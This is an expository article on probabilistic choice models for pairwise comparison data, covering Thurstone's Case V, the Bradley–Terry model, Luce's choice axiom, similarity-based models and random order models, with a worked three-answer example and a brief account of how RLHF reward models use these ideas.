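# Probabilistic choice models for learning preferences from pairwise comparisons

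## What pairwise comparisons record and what must be inferred

A probabilistic choice model describes mathematically how preferences produce choices when the same person, facing the same options, does not always choose the same way. Psychologists, economists and statisticians use such models to infer preferences from recorded choices. The records are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a rater, who may be a person or a computer model, sees two options and picks one. Researchers have collected comparisons of drinks, lotteries, chess players and moral values, and AI developers now collect them to learn which answers people want from a language model.

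People often contradict themselves, so we can't simply read a ranking directly from their choices. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, put the usual rate of reversal at 15 to 30 percent when people face the same pair of lotteries twice within a short time. In one experiment they describe, 92 people made 40 such choices twice and switched in 676 of 3,680 cases. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, preferred to build the probabilities of choice into the theory itself. They objected that if every switch were a sign of indifference, people would turn out to be indifferent between nearly everything.

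### A small data set

Suppose A, B and C are three answers to the same question and raters compare each pair 100 times. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 80 times. The choice probability p(A,B) is the probability that a rater who must pick between A and B picks A. From the counts, we can estimate that p(A,B) is about 0.6, though an estimate from 100 comparisons is typically off by four or five percentage points.

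These counts have no zero point. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two raters can give identical answers even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, two separate studies cannot be put on a common scale unless they share at least one option. The counts also hide indifference when the question forces a choice. In Cattelan's example, 303 Viennese students said where they would rather study abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. A forced choice would have recorded those 26 as preferring one city or the other.

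A single comparison does not show how strong a preference is. Choice frequencies may help, since an option that loses 80 times in 100 is plausibly further behind than one that loses 60 times. Davidson and Marschak quote an old adage from psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli) that differences people notice equally often are equal, unless people always or never notice them. The exception is needed because someone may always take six cents over five, and always take a large sum over nothing, without valuing the two gaps equally.

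### Preferences, orders and scores

A preference relation is a list of ordered pairs of options, where the rater prefers the first option in each pair to the second. The relation is transitive if, whenever the rater prefers x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. A linear order is a transitive relation that ranks all the options from best to worst without ties, so three options have six possible linear orders.

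A score, which economists call a utility, is a number assigned to each option. In the theory without randomness, the rater prefers the option with the higher score. Only the order of these scores matters, since, as Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) point out in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, any increasing transformation of them represents the same preferences equally well. In a probabilistic model, a higher score means that raters choose the option more often, and the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter.

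Some preferences fit neither a linear order nor a plain score. Given three cups of tea, each slightly sweeter than the last, a drinker with a sweet tooth may detect no difference between neighbouring cups and still prefer the third to the first. These preferences form a semiorder, in which the drinker prefers one option to another only when its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Preference is transitive in a semiorder, but indifference may not be.

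### Three places for the randomness

A model must explain why a rater's choices vary. One possibility is that each option has a stable underlying score, but a random disturbance shifts it each time the rater considers the option, and the rater picks whichever option seems better at that moment. The rater's choice then reverses often between options with close scores and seldom between options with distant ones. Economists call these Fechner models, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner.

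On this reading of the data, A has the highest score, C the lowest, and B is halfway between them, because A beats B as often as B beats C. The link function, which turns a difference in scores into a choice probability, must then return 60 percent for one step between neighboring scores and 80 percent for two steps. Some increasing function can do this. Davidson and Marschak showed that three options can be given scores of this general kind whenever the choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which here requires only that A beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. The two commonly used curves, the logistic and the normal, fit less well, because if one step gives 60 percent, both give about 69 percent for two.

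The second possibility is that the rater always has a definite ranking and reports it correctly, but the ranking itself changes. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a doctoral student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking on any given day is transitive. But her choices look intransitive when the days are pooled, because she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30 cases each.

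The running data could arise in the same way if the ranking, from best to worst, were ABC on 40 percent of occasions and ACB, BAC and CBA on 20 percent each. A ranks above C in the first three, which together account for 80 percent of occasions. These percentages could equally be shares of people. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes variation between people with different preferences from variation within one person. Counts pooled over raters do not separate the two.

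Alternatively, the rater may have a settled preference but report it unreliably. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes the tremble model, in which the rater has a fixed probability of trembling, or picking an option at random. A random pick between two options is wrong half the time, so a rater who ranks A, B, C and trembles on 80 percent of trials would choose A over B 60 times in 100. Choosing A over C 80 times in 100 would require trembling on only 40 percent of trials. The model therefore needs a separate error rate for each pair, 40 percent for A against B and for B against C, and 20 percent for A against C. Regenwetter and colleagues accept this kind of explanation for people who answer consistently, but call it unsatisfying when error rates come close to 50 percent, and 40 percent is already high for someone with a settled preference.

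Experiments suggest that more than one of these sources is usually at work. Loomes and colleagues point to pairs of lotteries in which one was clearly better, usually because it offered a higher chance of the best prize and a lower chance of the worst. The difference in value was mostly small, so noisy scores should have led to many wrong choices, but people chose the worse lottery in only 13 of 920 cases, under 1.5 percent. Changing preferences explain this more easily, since every reasonable ranking puts the better lottery first, and an occasional slip, or tremble, can explain the 13 exceptions. Noisy scores could still fit the result if people spotted the worse lottery and discarded it before weighing the two. But in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) also found that changing preferences plus a tremble best fit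 data from two groups of 46 people who each faced 90 choices.

People may also differ in how their choices arise from their preferences. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, reanalysed data published by Kalenscher and colleagues in 2010, in which 30 people each compared lotteries 200 times. A model with a changing transitive preference fit six people best, and one with a fixed transitive preference and errors fit eight best. Models that allow intransitive preferences fit seven, and there was too little evidence to classify the other nine.

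A wrong assumption about why choices vary can lead to a wrong conclusion about the preference. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) gives the example of a hypothetical person choosing between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person's attitude to risk fluctuates but favours the sure $5 on most occasions. With noise added to the response as well, the person takes the gamble 53 percent of the time. The noise reverses choices more often when the person is cautious, because the two options then look nearly equal, than when the person is bold and the gamble looks much better. Someone who inferred the preference from the majority of choices would wrongly conclude that the person usually favours the gamble.

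### Likelihood, axioms and identifiability

Nobody observes scores, rankings or slips directly, so a model can be compared with the data only through the choice probabilities it implies. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the observed data under the model with that value. The probability of exactly 60 wins for A in 100 comparisons is about 8 percent if p(A,B) is 0.6 and about 1 percent if it is 0.5, so the likelihood of 0.6 is about 7.5 times that of 0.5. Fitting a model usually means looking for the parameter values with the highest likelihood. A high likelihood does not mean that the model is true, and quite different models can have the same likelihood.

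Transitivity is an axiom about preferences, meaning a precisely stated condition that a theory takes as its starting point. The data are choice frequencies, so testing the axiom requires a version of it for choice probabilities. One version, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if raters choose x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. This condition holds whenever raters have a settled linear order and error rates below one half. A changing order can violate it, as in the example of the advisor with three classrooms.

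Preference orders that change from one choice to the next also limit which choice frequencies are possible. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student's friend has an advisor who chooses the alumni center over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop only 70 percent of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these frequencies, because the last would have to be at least 80 percent. A mixture of rankings can therefore explain the choices of the advisor who looked irrational but not those of the friend's advisor, who looked sensible.

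A model can be tested only through conditions like these, which rule out some combinations of choice probabilities. Observers check whether the data fall among those combinations. The data in the running example satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. They also satisfy the restriction on changing orders, which requires only that A beat C at least 20 percent of the time. They are strong evidence against a single tremble rate, which would make all three probabilities equal, because chance alone seldom produces a gap as wide as that between 60 and 80 in samples of 100.

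A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value uniquely, so identifiability does not depend on sample size. The table shows two mixtures of rankings that both give pairwise percentages of exactly 60, 60 and 80, which means that these percentages alone cannot distinguish the two mixtures.

| Ranking, best first | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
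| A, B, C | 40% | 20% |
| A, C, B | 20% | 30% |
| B, A, C | 20% | 30% |
| B, C, A | 0% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 10% |
| C, B, A | 20% | 0% |

A fifth of the rankings in the first mixture put C first and A last, but none in the second do. No number of further comparisons of the same three pairs would show which mixture is right. Scores raise a milder form of the problem, because adding the same number to every score changes none of the differences between scores, and hence none of the choice probabilities.

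### From psychophysics to language models

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modeled the randomness in comparisons as normally distributed disturbances to momentary scores. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a closely related model for rating chess players, which drew little notice. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* how Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now named after them. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve as its link function. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the model from an axiom about how choices from a large set relate to choices from a smaller one. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, studied models in which the ranking itself is random.

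Knowledge space theory began in education. Doignon and Falmagne (1985) described what a student knows as the set of problems the student can solve. They were dissatisfied with tests that reduce competence to a number, as they explain in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015). A preference relation is also a set, made up of ordered pairs, so a model that infers a hidden set from fallible answers can apply to preferences. Doignon and Falmagne later studied how preferences change over time, and in *Stochastic Evolution of Rationality* (1997) they connect that work to Block and Marschak's random rankings.

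In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has since become a standard way to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then ask raters to compare pairs of the model's answers and fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, usually using the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the first step.

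## Models that give each option one score

The simplest models of noisy scores give each option one fixed number and let only the difference between two numbers affect the choice. If u(a) is the score of option a, then

p(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)),

where F is the link function. F rises from 0 to 1, and F(−x) = 1 − F(x), because the rater must pick one of the two options. Equal scores therefore give 50 percent. Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model both have this form and differ only in the curve they use for F.

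### Thurstone's Case V

In Thurstone's model, the rater picks the option that makes the stronger momentary impression, u(a) + X(a), where X(a) is the random disturbance. In Case V, the strictest of Thurstone's five versions of the model, every disturbance has a normal distribution with the same variance σ². Suppose also that the disturbances are independent.

The rater picks a over b when u(a) + X(a) is greater than u(b) + X(b), or equivalently when X(b) − X(a) is less than u(a) − u(b). The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs, 2σ². Dividing by the standard deviation gives

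p(a,b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / σ√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x. Scores have no natural unit, so we can choose one that makes σ√2 equal to 1.

Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves that Case V makes the same predictions whether the disturbances are independent or all equally correlated. For example, a good mood may make a rater like every option more by the same amount, which doesn't change any choice.

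In the running data, A beats B 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.253 between their scores. The gap between B and C is the same, so A's score is 0.507 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability Φ(0.507), or 69.4 percent.

Thurstone had no psychological reason for choosing the normal curve. Yellott quotes him suggesting that researchers might try triangular and other distributions to see whether they fit better.

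### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve:

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

If we write v(a) for e^u(a) and call it the strength of a, the formula becomes

p(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

An option with strength 3 beats an option with strength 2 three times in five. The odds of a over b, p(a,b)/p(b,a), are v(a)/v(b), so odds multiply along a chain of options. In the running data, the odds are 3 to 2 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over C. The model therefore predicts odds of 9 to 4 for A over C, or 69.2 percent. Strengths of 9 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C produce these figures. With equal odds at each step, matching the observed 80 percent for A over C would require odds of 2 to 1, and A would then beat B 67 percent of the time instead of the observed 60 percent.

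### Luce's choice axiom

Luce reached the same formula without mentioning noise. His axiom concerns choices from sets of any size. Write P(a,T) for the probability that the rater picks a from the set T, and P(S,T) for the probability that the pick from T falls somewhere in the smaller set S. The axiom requires that

P(a,T) = P(a,S) × P(S,T)

whenever S contains a. For example, the probability that a diner orders salmon from the full menu must equal the probability that they order some fish dish, times the probability that they would order salmon from a menu of only the fish dishes.

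Suppose that no choice probability is zero, and let S be the pair {a,b}. The axiom gives P(a,T) = p(a,b) × P(S,T) and P(b,T) = p(b,a) × P(S,T). Dividing one by the other gives

P(a,T) / P(b,T) = p(a,b) / p(b,a).

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so the odds of choosing a over b are the same whatever other options are available. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

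Let T be the set of all options and define the strength v(a) as P(a,T). Rearranging the axiom gives P(a,S) = P(a,T)/P(S,T), so the probability of picking a from any set S is v(a) divided by the sum of the strengths in S. For a pair, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Multiplying every strength by the same positive constant leaves these probabilities the same. No other change to the strengths does, because v(a)/v(b) must equal the odds of picking a over b. Strengths therefore form a ratio scale, like weights. The unit is arbitrary, but one option can meaningfully be called twice as strong as another.

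If answers A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 4, a rater offered all three at once would pick A 47 percent of the time, B 32 percent and C 21 percent.

Luce had a separate rule for choice probabilities of zero. Horan explains in *Extended Luce Rules* that, under this rule, an option that always loses to some other option in the set can be removed without affecting the choices among the rest.

### The product rule

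Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that the choice axiom says nothing about pairs alone. The only subsets of {a,b} that contain a are the pair itself and a by itself, and in both cases the axiom is trivially true. For pairwise comparisons, the product rule does the same job:

p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) = p(b,a) p(c,b) p(a,c).

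If a rater answers the three questions independently, the left-hand side is the probability that the answers form the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, and the right-hand side is the probability of the opposite cycle. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model do sometimes answer in cycles, but both directions are equally likely. Conversely, Luce and Suppes showed in 1965 that if every three options satisfy the rule and no probability is zero, the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce all the pairwise probabilities.

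In the running data the two products are 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072 and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128, so the rule fails. Keeping the two 60 percent figures and solving for p(A,C) gives 0.36/0.52, which is again 69 percent. But each of the three observed percentages is an estimate from 100 comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about 13 percent of the time, so these counts are only weak evidence against it.

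### When the choice of link matters

The logistic and normal curves give almost the same answer for the running data, but they differ more when the contests are lopsided. The table shows what each model predicts for A over C when A beats B as often as B beats C. It includes a third model, which Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969 for choices by animals. In this model, each option has a threshold, and the animal's level of excitation fluctuates. If the excitation passes only one threshold, the animal picks that option. If it passes both, the animal picks at random, and if it passes neither, the animal waits for another fluctuation. Yellott shows that for pairs this is equivalent to a single-score model with a third link.

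| A over B, and B over C | Dawkins | Bradley–Terry (logistic) | Thurstone (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

In the last row, the logistic model predicts that C will upset A once in 82 contests, and the normal model once in about 193. This difference matters for predicting rare upsets, but detecting it takes a lot of data. In 1,000 comparisons of A with C, we would expect about 12 upsets under the logistic model and 5 under the normal model. According to Yellott, all three models fit Dawkins's own pairwise data very well.

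If raters prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 60 percent of the time, none of the three link functions can give an 80 percent chance that they prefer A to C. Each curve is steepest at a tie and flattens out from there, so the second step can't add more to the probability than the first. The first step raises it from 50 to 60 percent, so two steps can reach 70 percent at most. A link function that reached 80 percent would have to be steeper away from a tie than near it, as if raters barely noticed small differences.

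### Which noise produces Luce's model

Luce derived his model from an axiom, but it can also be derived from noise, as Thurstone's is. For pairs, only the distribution of the difference X(b) − X(a) matters. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that a model with independent noise agrees with Luce's on pairs exactly when this difference follows the logistic curve. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later found that giving each option's noise a double exponential distribution, in which the probability that X is at most x is exp(−e^−x), produces Luce's model for sets of any size.

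This works because X can be written as −ln Y, where Y is the random waiting time of an alarm clock that is equally likely to ring at any moment, however long it has been silent. The option with the highest u + X is then the one with the lowest Y/v. Dividing the waiting time by v makes the clock run v times as fast, so the chosen option is the one whose clock rings first. A clock's chance of ringing first is its speed divided by the total speed of all the clocks, which is Luce's formula.

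Suppose the disturbances are independent and all have the same distribution. By Yellott's theorem, the model then agrees with Luce's axiom on choices from both pairs and triples only if that distribution is double exponential.

Choices from pairs are not enough to establish this, because different distributions of the disturbances can give the same distribution of differences. The double exponential distribution has a longer tail on the right. If it is flipped so that the longer tail is on the left, the difference between two disturbances keeps the same symmetric logistic distribution. When A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 4, both versions predict that the rater picks A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 60 percent and A over C 69 percent. If the rater sees all three answers, the original version predicts 47, 32 and 21 percent for A, B and C, and the flipped version predicts 50,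 32 and 18. Yellott also cites a third distribution with logistic differences, which R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. Normal noise is an exception, because if the difference between two independent disturbances is normal, then so is each disturbance, as Harald Cramér proved in 1936.

The lopsidedness of the noise also explains a result of Luce's. If raters pick the worst option in a set by taking the lowest momentary impression, their choices of the best and of the worst can't both satisfy Luce's axiom unless all the options are equally good. This is because looking for the lowest impression amounts to flipping the noise, and lopsided noise has a different shape when flipped. Yellott avoids the problem by assuming that raters who look for the worst option reverse the scores but not the noise.

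Yellott argues for double exponential noise by considering duplicate options. Suppose a guest chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and the host then sets out ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the guest's chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. If every serving has its own independent disturbance, this holds in general only for the double exponential distribution. The largest of ten such disturbances has the same distribution as a single one, shifted upwards by a fixed amount, and the shift is the same for all three drinks.

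### The red bus and the blue bus

The argument about drinks works only if the host multiplies all of them equally. If all three drinks have equal scores and the host adds a second cup of coffee but no more tea or milk, Luce's model raises the probability of coffee from a third to a half. Gérard Debreu made this kind of objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. The famous version is about buses, but Debreu's own example was about music, with a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors (Blavatskyy, 2024, *Debreu's choice model*).

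Suppose a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by blue bus, so both have a strength of 1. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. Luce's model gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the commuter drives less often than before. It seems far more likely that the commuter would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. That would raise the odds of the car against the blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA.

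Three equal scores describe the pairs in this example perfectly, because the car ties with each bus and the buses tie with each other. The problem arises when someone uses those scores to predict choices from larger sets.

A variant of the example shows that single-score models can also fail when there are only two options to compare. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces it to Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and L. J. Savage. In Savage's version, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, and immediately prefers it to the first, but still can't choose between it and the pony. Suppose the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 95 percent of the time, and picks the plain one over the pony half the time. The plain bicycle and the pony then have equal scores, so any single-score model predicts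 that the child will also pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony 95 percent of the time. The child's hesitation suggests a figure much closer to 50 percent.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

The child's choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, the strictest of three conditions that extend transitivity to choice probabilities. All three apply when raters choose a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, but each sets a different minimum for how often raters must then choose a over c.

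| Condition | How often raters must choose a over c | If the other two figures are 60% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate | At least as often as the smaller of the two figures | At least 60% |
| Strong | At least as often as the larger of the two figures | At least 80% |

He and Natenzon use a slightly stricter version of the moderate condition, in which the third probability must exceed the smaller of the other two unless all three are equal. No finite amount of data can distinguish the two versions.

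Every single-score model satisfies all three conditions. If a scores at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then the gap between a and c is at least as wide as the gap between a and b or between b and c, and a wider gap means a higher probability of choosing the higher-scoring option. So if choices violate strong transitivity, no single-score model can describe them, whatever its link function. Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved a converse in 1969. If choices satisfy a version of strong transitivity that also preserves strict inequalities, then each option can be given one score such that the choice probability rises with the score of the first option and falls with the score of the second.

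The running data satisfy even the strong condition, so single scores could fit them with a different link. No change of link would make single scores fit the child's choices.

The problem in the child's example has also appeared in an experiment. He and Natenzon describe a study by Tversky and Russo in which people identified the larger of two rectangles 85 percent of the time when the shapes were similar, but only 67 percent of the time when the shapes differed, although the difference in area was the same.

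We could respond by requiring only weak transitivity, since Tversky wrote that inconsistency alone cannot explain violations of it, but this would rule out very little. It would allow a to beat b 95 percent of the time, b to beat c 95 percent, and a to beat c only 51 percent. To measure how much the moderate condition adds, He and Natenzon count the orderings of the choice probabilities by size that each condition allows. With three options, the moderate condition allows two thirds of the orderings that the weak one allows, and with five options, fewer than one in 17.

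### Models that take similarity into account

Several models handle the bus and bicycle examples by making similar options easier to compare. The nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978, sorts the options into groups called nests. It works like the Bradley–Terry model when two options are in different nests. If they are in the same nest, it first divides the difference in their scores by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that small differences affect the choice more. If the two bicycles share a nest with λ = 0.05 and the bell adds 0.2 to the score, the bicycle with the bell beats the plain one 98 percent of the time but beats the pony only 55 percent of the time. If two equally good buses share a nest with the same λ, the commuter drives 49 percent of the time and takes each bus about 25 percent of the time.

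Thurstone's model can do much the same if the disturbances of similar options are correlated. Whatever makes the child keener on one bicycle at a given moment also makes them keener on the other, so most of the noise cancels when the child compares the two. Suppose each disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 and the bell again adds 0.2. If the disturbances of the two bicycles have a correlation of 0.99, the child picks the one with the bell 92 percent of the time. If the pony's disturbance is independent of both, the bicycle with the bell beats the pony only 56 percent of the time. This works only if the correlations differ between pairs, and whether they can be estimated from data is a question of identifiability.

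Tversky's elimination by aspects, from 1972, drops the idea of noisy scores altogether. Each option is a bundle of aspects, such as having pedals or being alive, and each aspect has a weight. The rater picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely to come up, and discards every option that lacks it. The rater repeats this until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share can't eliminate anything, so in a pairwise comparison only the differences count:

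p(a,b) = (weight of what only a has) / (weight of what only a has + weight of what only b has).

The bicycle with the bell has every aspect of the plain one plus a bell, so it is always chosen over the plain one. If the pony and the plain bicycle each have aspects worth 10, with none in common, and the bell is worth 0.5, then the bicycle with the bell is chosen over the pony with probability 10.5/20.5, or about 51 percent. For the buses, suppose the car's aspects are worth 10, the aspects that both buses share are worth 9, and each color is worth 1. The commuter is equally likely to choose the car or the bus when only one bus is available. When all three options are available, the commuter chooses the car with probability 10/21, or about 48 percent. If an aspect shared by the buses is selected first, the car is eliminated and color decides between the buses.

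He and Natenzon show that for pairs these three models are all special cases of one formula:

p(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b)),

where d(a,b) measures how different the two options are. Like a distance on a map, d must satisfy the triangle inequality, so that going from a to c directly is never longer than going by way of b. They prove that choice probabilities fit this formula exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. One direction is easy to see. If a scores above b and b above c, the gap in score between a and c is the sum of the two smaller gaps, while the distance between them is at most the sum of the two smaller distances. The ratio for a and c therefore can't be lower than both of the other ratios.

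The distance can also come from measured features of the options, as He and Natenzon (2023) propose in *Random Choice and Differentiation*. In their example, two political candidates are equally good but have very different platforms, and a weaker third candidate has a platform similar to the first's. The third candidate loses heavily to the first, because voters mostly compare their quality. The third loses to the second by less, because many voters prefer the third's platform.

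The nested logit model can fit the running data (60, 60 and 80 percent) exactly if A and C share a nest with λ at about 0.58 and B is on its own. Perhaps A and C are both long answers and B is a short one. But the model uses three adjustable numbers (two score gaps and λ) to fit three percentages, so the fit is no evidence for this explanation.

### For and against a single score

Single-score models have few parameters to estimate. For example, 100 options form 4,950 pairs but need only 99 estimated scores, since we can fix one score at zero. We can also use the scores to predict choices between two options that nobody has compared, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. A model that gave each pair its own distance, with no further restrictions, could not predict these choices.

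Giving each option a single score sometimes loses very little information. Cattelan fitted Thurstone's model to the Viennese students' comparisons of six universities, counting each answer of "no preference" as half a vote for each university. With Stockholm fixed at zero, the other five scores run from 0.24 for Milan to 0.98 for London. With these five scores, the model predicts the vote shares in all 15 pairs to within four percentage points. For example, London's predicted and actual shares against Paris are both 66 percent.

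The logistic link also has theoretical support. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that it follows from some standard models of decision-making, including one in which the decision-maker gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option strongly enough, and one in which attention takes effort.

The main argument against a single score is that options can differ in kind as well as in quality. A single score describes comparisons well when the options are all about equally different, and badly when some pairs are near-duplicates and others have little in common. In the second case, the errors go in a predictable direction. Suppose raters compare two drafts of an answer that are identical except for a spelling mistake in one. Nearly all of them will choose the clean draft, so a single-score model will give it a much higher score. If the draft with the mistake ties with an unrelated answer, the model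 will then predict that the clean draft beats that answer nearly every time. More comparisons of the two drafts would only strengthen this prediction, and someone would have to compare the clean draft with the unrelated answer to find out that it is wrong.

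## Models in which the preference order varies

The random order model has no fixed scores. On each occasion the rater has some linear order of all the options in mind and picks whichever of the two on offer stands higher in it, but the order can change from one occasion to the next. If w(r) is the probability that the rater has ranking r in mind, then

p(a,b) = the sum of w(r) over all rankings r that place a above b.

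The probabilities w(r) can take any values that add up to 1. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) call this a mixture model because the name "random preference" might suggest that all rankings are equally likely.

Unlike a single-score model, the random order model can describe a child who can't choose between a pony and a bicycle but nearly always prefers a bicycle with a bell to a plain one. Suppose the child ranks the pony above both bicycles half the time and below both the other half, and in either case ranks the bicycle with the bell above the plain one 95 percent of the time. Each bicycle then beats the pony exactly half the time.

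### The link with random utility

In a random utility model, each option has a score that varies at random, and the rater picks the option with the highest score at that moment. The scores can have any distribution and any correlations. Block and Marschak showed that if two options never tie, the model is equivalent to a distribution over rankings.

Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, gives a short proof that random scores and random rankings produce the same choice probabilities. Each combination of scores puts the options in some order. The probability of the ranking ABC is the total probability of all the score combinations that produce it, and likewise for the other rankings. Replacing scores with rankings doesn't change the choices, because they depend only on which score is higher. Conversely, a distribution over rankings can be turned into one over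 scores by giving the lowest option in each ranking a score of 1, the next a score of 2, and so on.

Thurstone's model, with or without correlated disturbances, and the Bradley–Terry model are therefore special cases of the random order model, so any restriction that holds for all random order models also holds for them. In the alarm clock picture of the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking is the order in which the clocks ring. If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 4, A rings first with probability 9/19 and B then rings before C with probability 6/10, so the ranking ABC has a probability of 28 percent.

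### The triangle inequality

Take three statements about a ranking: a is above b, b is above c, and c is above a. No ranking can satisfy all three, because they form a cycle, so every ranking satisfies either one or two of them. The average over any mixture of rankings is therefore at most two:

p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. The name is clearer if we apply the inequality to the reverse cycle and rearrange it as p(a,c) ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c), which resembles the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. In the running data, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.4 in one direction and 1.6 in the other, both below the limit.

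Some mixtures of rankings reach the limit. Suppose a rater has the rankings abc, bca and cab in mind a third of the time each. Two of the three rankings place a above b, two place b above c, and two place c above a, so each of these choice probabilities is 2/3 and their sum is exactly 2. Weak stochastic transitivity fails although every ranking is transitive. In voting theory, this is the Condorcet paradox, in which majority votes form a cycle even though every voter has a consistent ranking.

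No other distribution gives these probabilities. The remaining rankings, acb, bac and cba, each satisfy only one of the three statements, so giving them any weight would bring the sum below 2.

The rater's actual answers can also form a cycle. If the rater draws a fresh ranking for each of the three questions, the answers form a cycle in one direction with probability 8/27 and in the other with probability 1/27. The three answers are therefore intransitive a third of the time, even though each ranking the rater draws is transitive.

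If a rater chooses a over b, b over c and c over a with probability 0.7 each, the three probabilities add up to 2.1 and no distribution over rankings fits them. To choose this way without making mistakes, the rater would have to hold all three preferences at once at least a tenth of the time.

### The shape of the permitted probabilities

Three options form three pairs, so we can plot any set of choice probabilities as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. A rater who never changes ranking always answers the same way, which makes each probability either 0 or 1 and puts the point at a corner. Six of the cube's eight corners correspond to rankings, and the other two to the possible cycles.

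Mixing rankings means taking a weighted average of their corners. The weighted averages of a finite set of points fill the smallest solid without dents that contains them all, and this solid has flat sides. The same is true in higher dimensions, where the solid is called a polytope, and the polytope whose corners are the rankings is the linear ordering polytope. A set of pairwise choice probabilities fits the random order model exactly when its point lies inside this polytope or on its surface.

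For three options, the polytope is the cube with its two cyclic corners cut off by the two triangle inequalities. Each cut passes through the three neighboring corners and removes a pyramid with a sixth of the cube's volume, so two thirds of the cube remains. Weak stochastic transitivity removes only a quarter of the volume, in two small cubes.

The difference grows with the number of options. Regenwetter and colleagues report that with five options the random order model permits only 5 percent of the possible combinations of choice probabilities, even though it allows any mixture of the 120 rankings. They contrast this with an earlier remark by Loomes and Sugden that random preference models are difficult to reject.

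### From six options onwards

A finite list of inequalities, one for each flat side, completely describes any polytope. The simple ones here require each probability to lie between 0 and 1. T. Dridi proved in 1980 that these and the triangle inequalities make up the complete list for up to five options, but not for six or more. The theorem appears in *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015).

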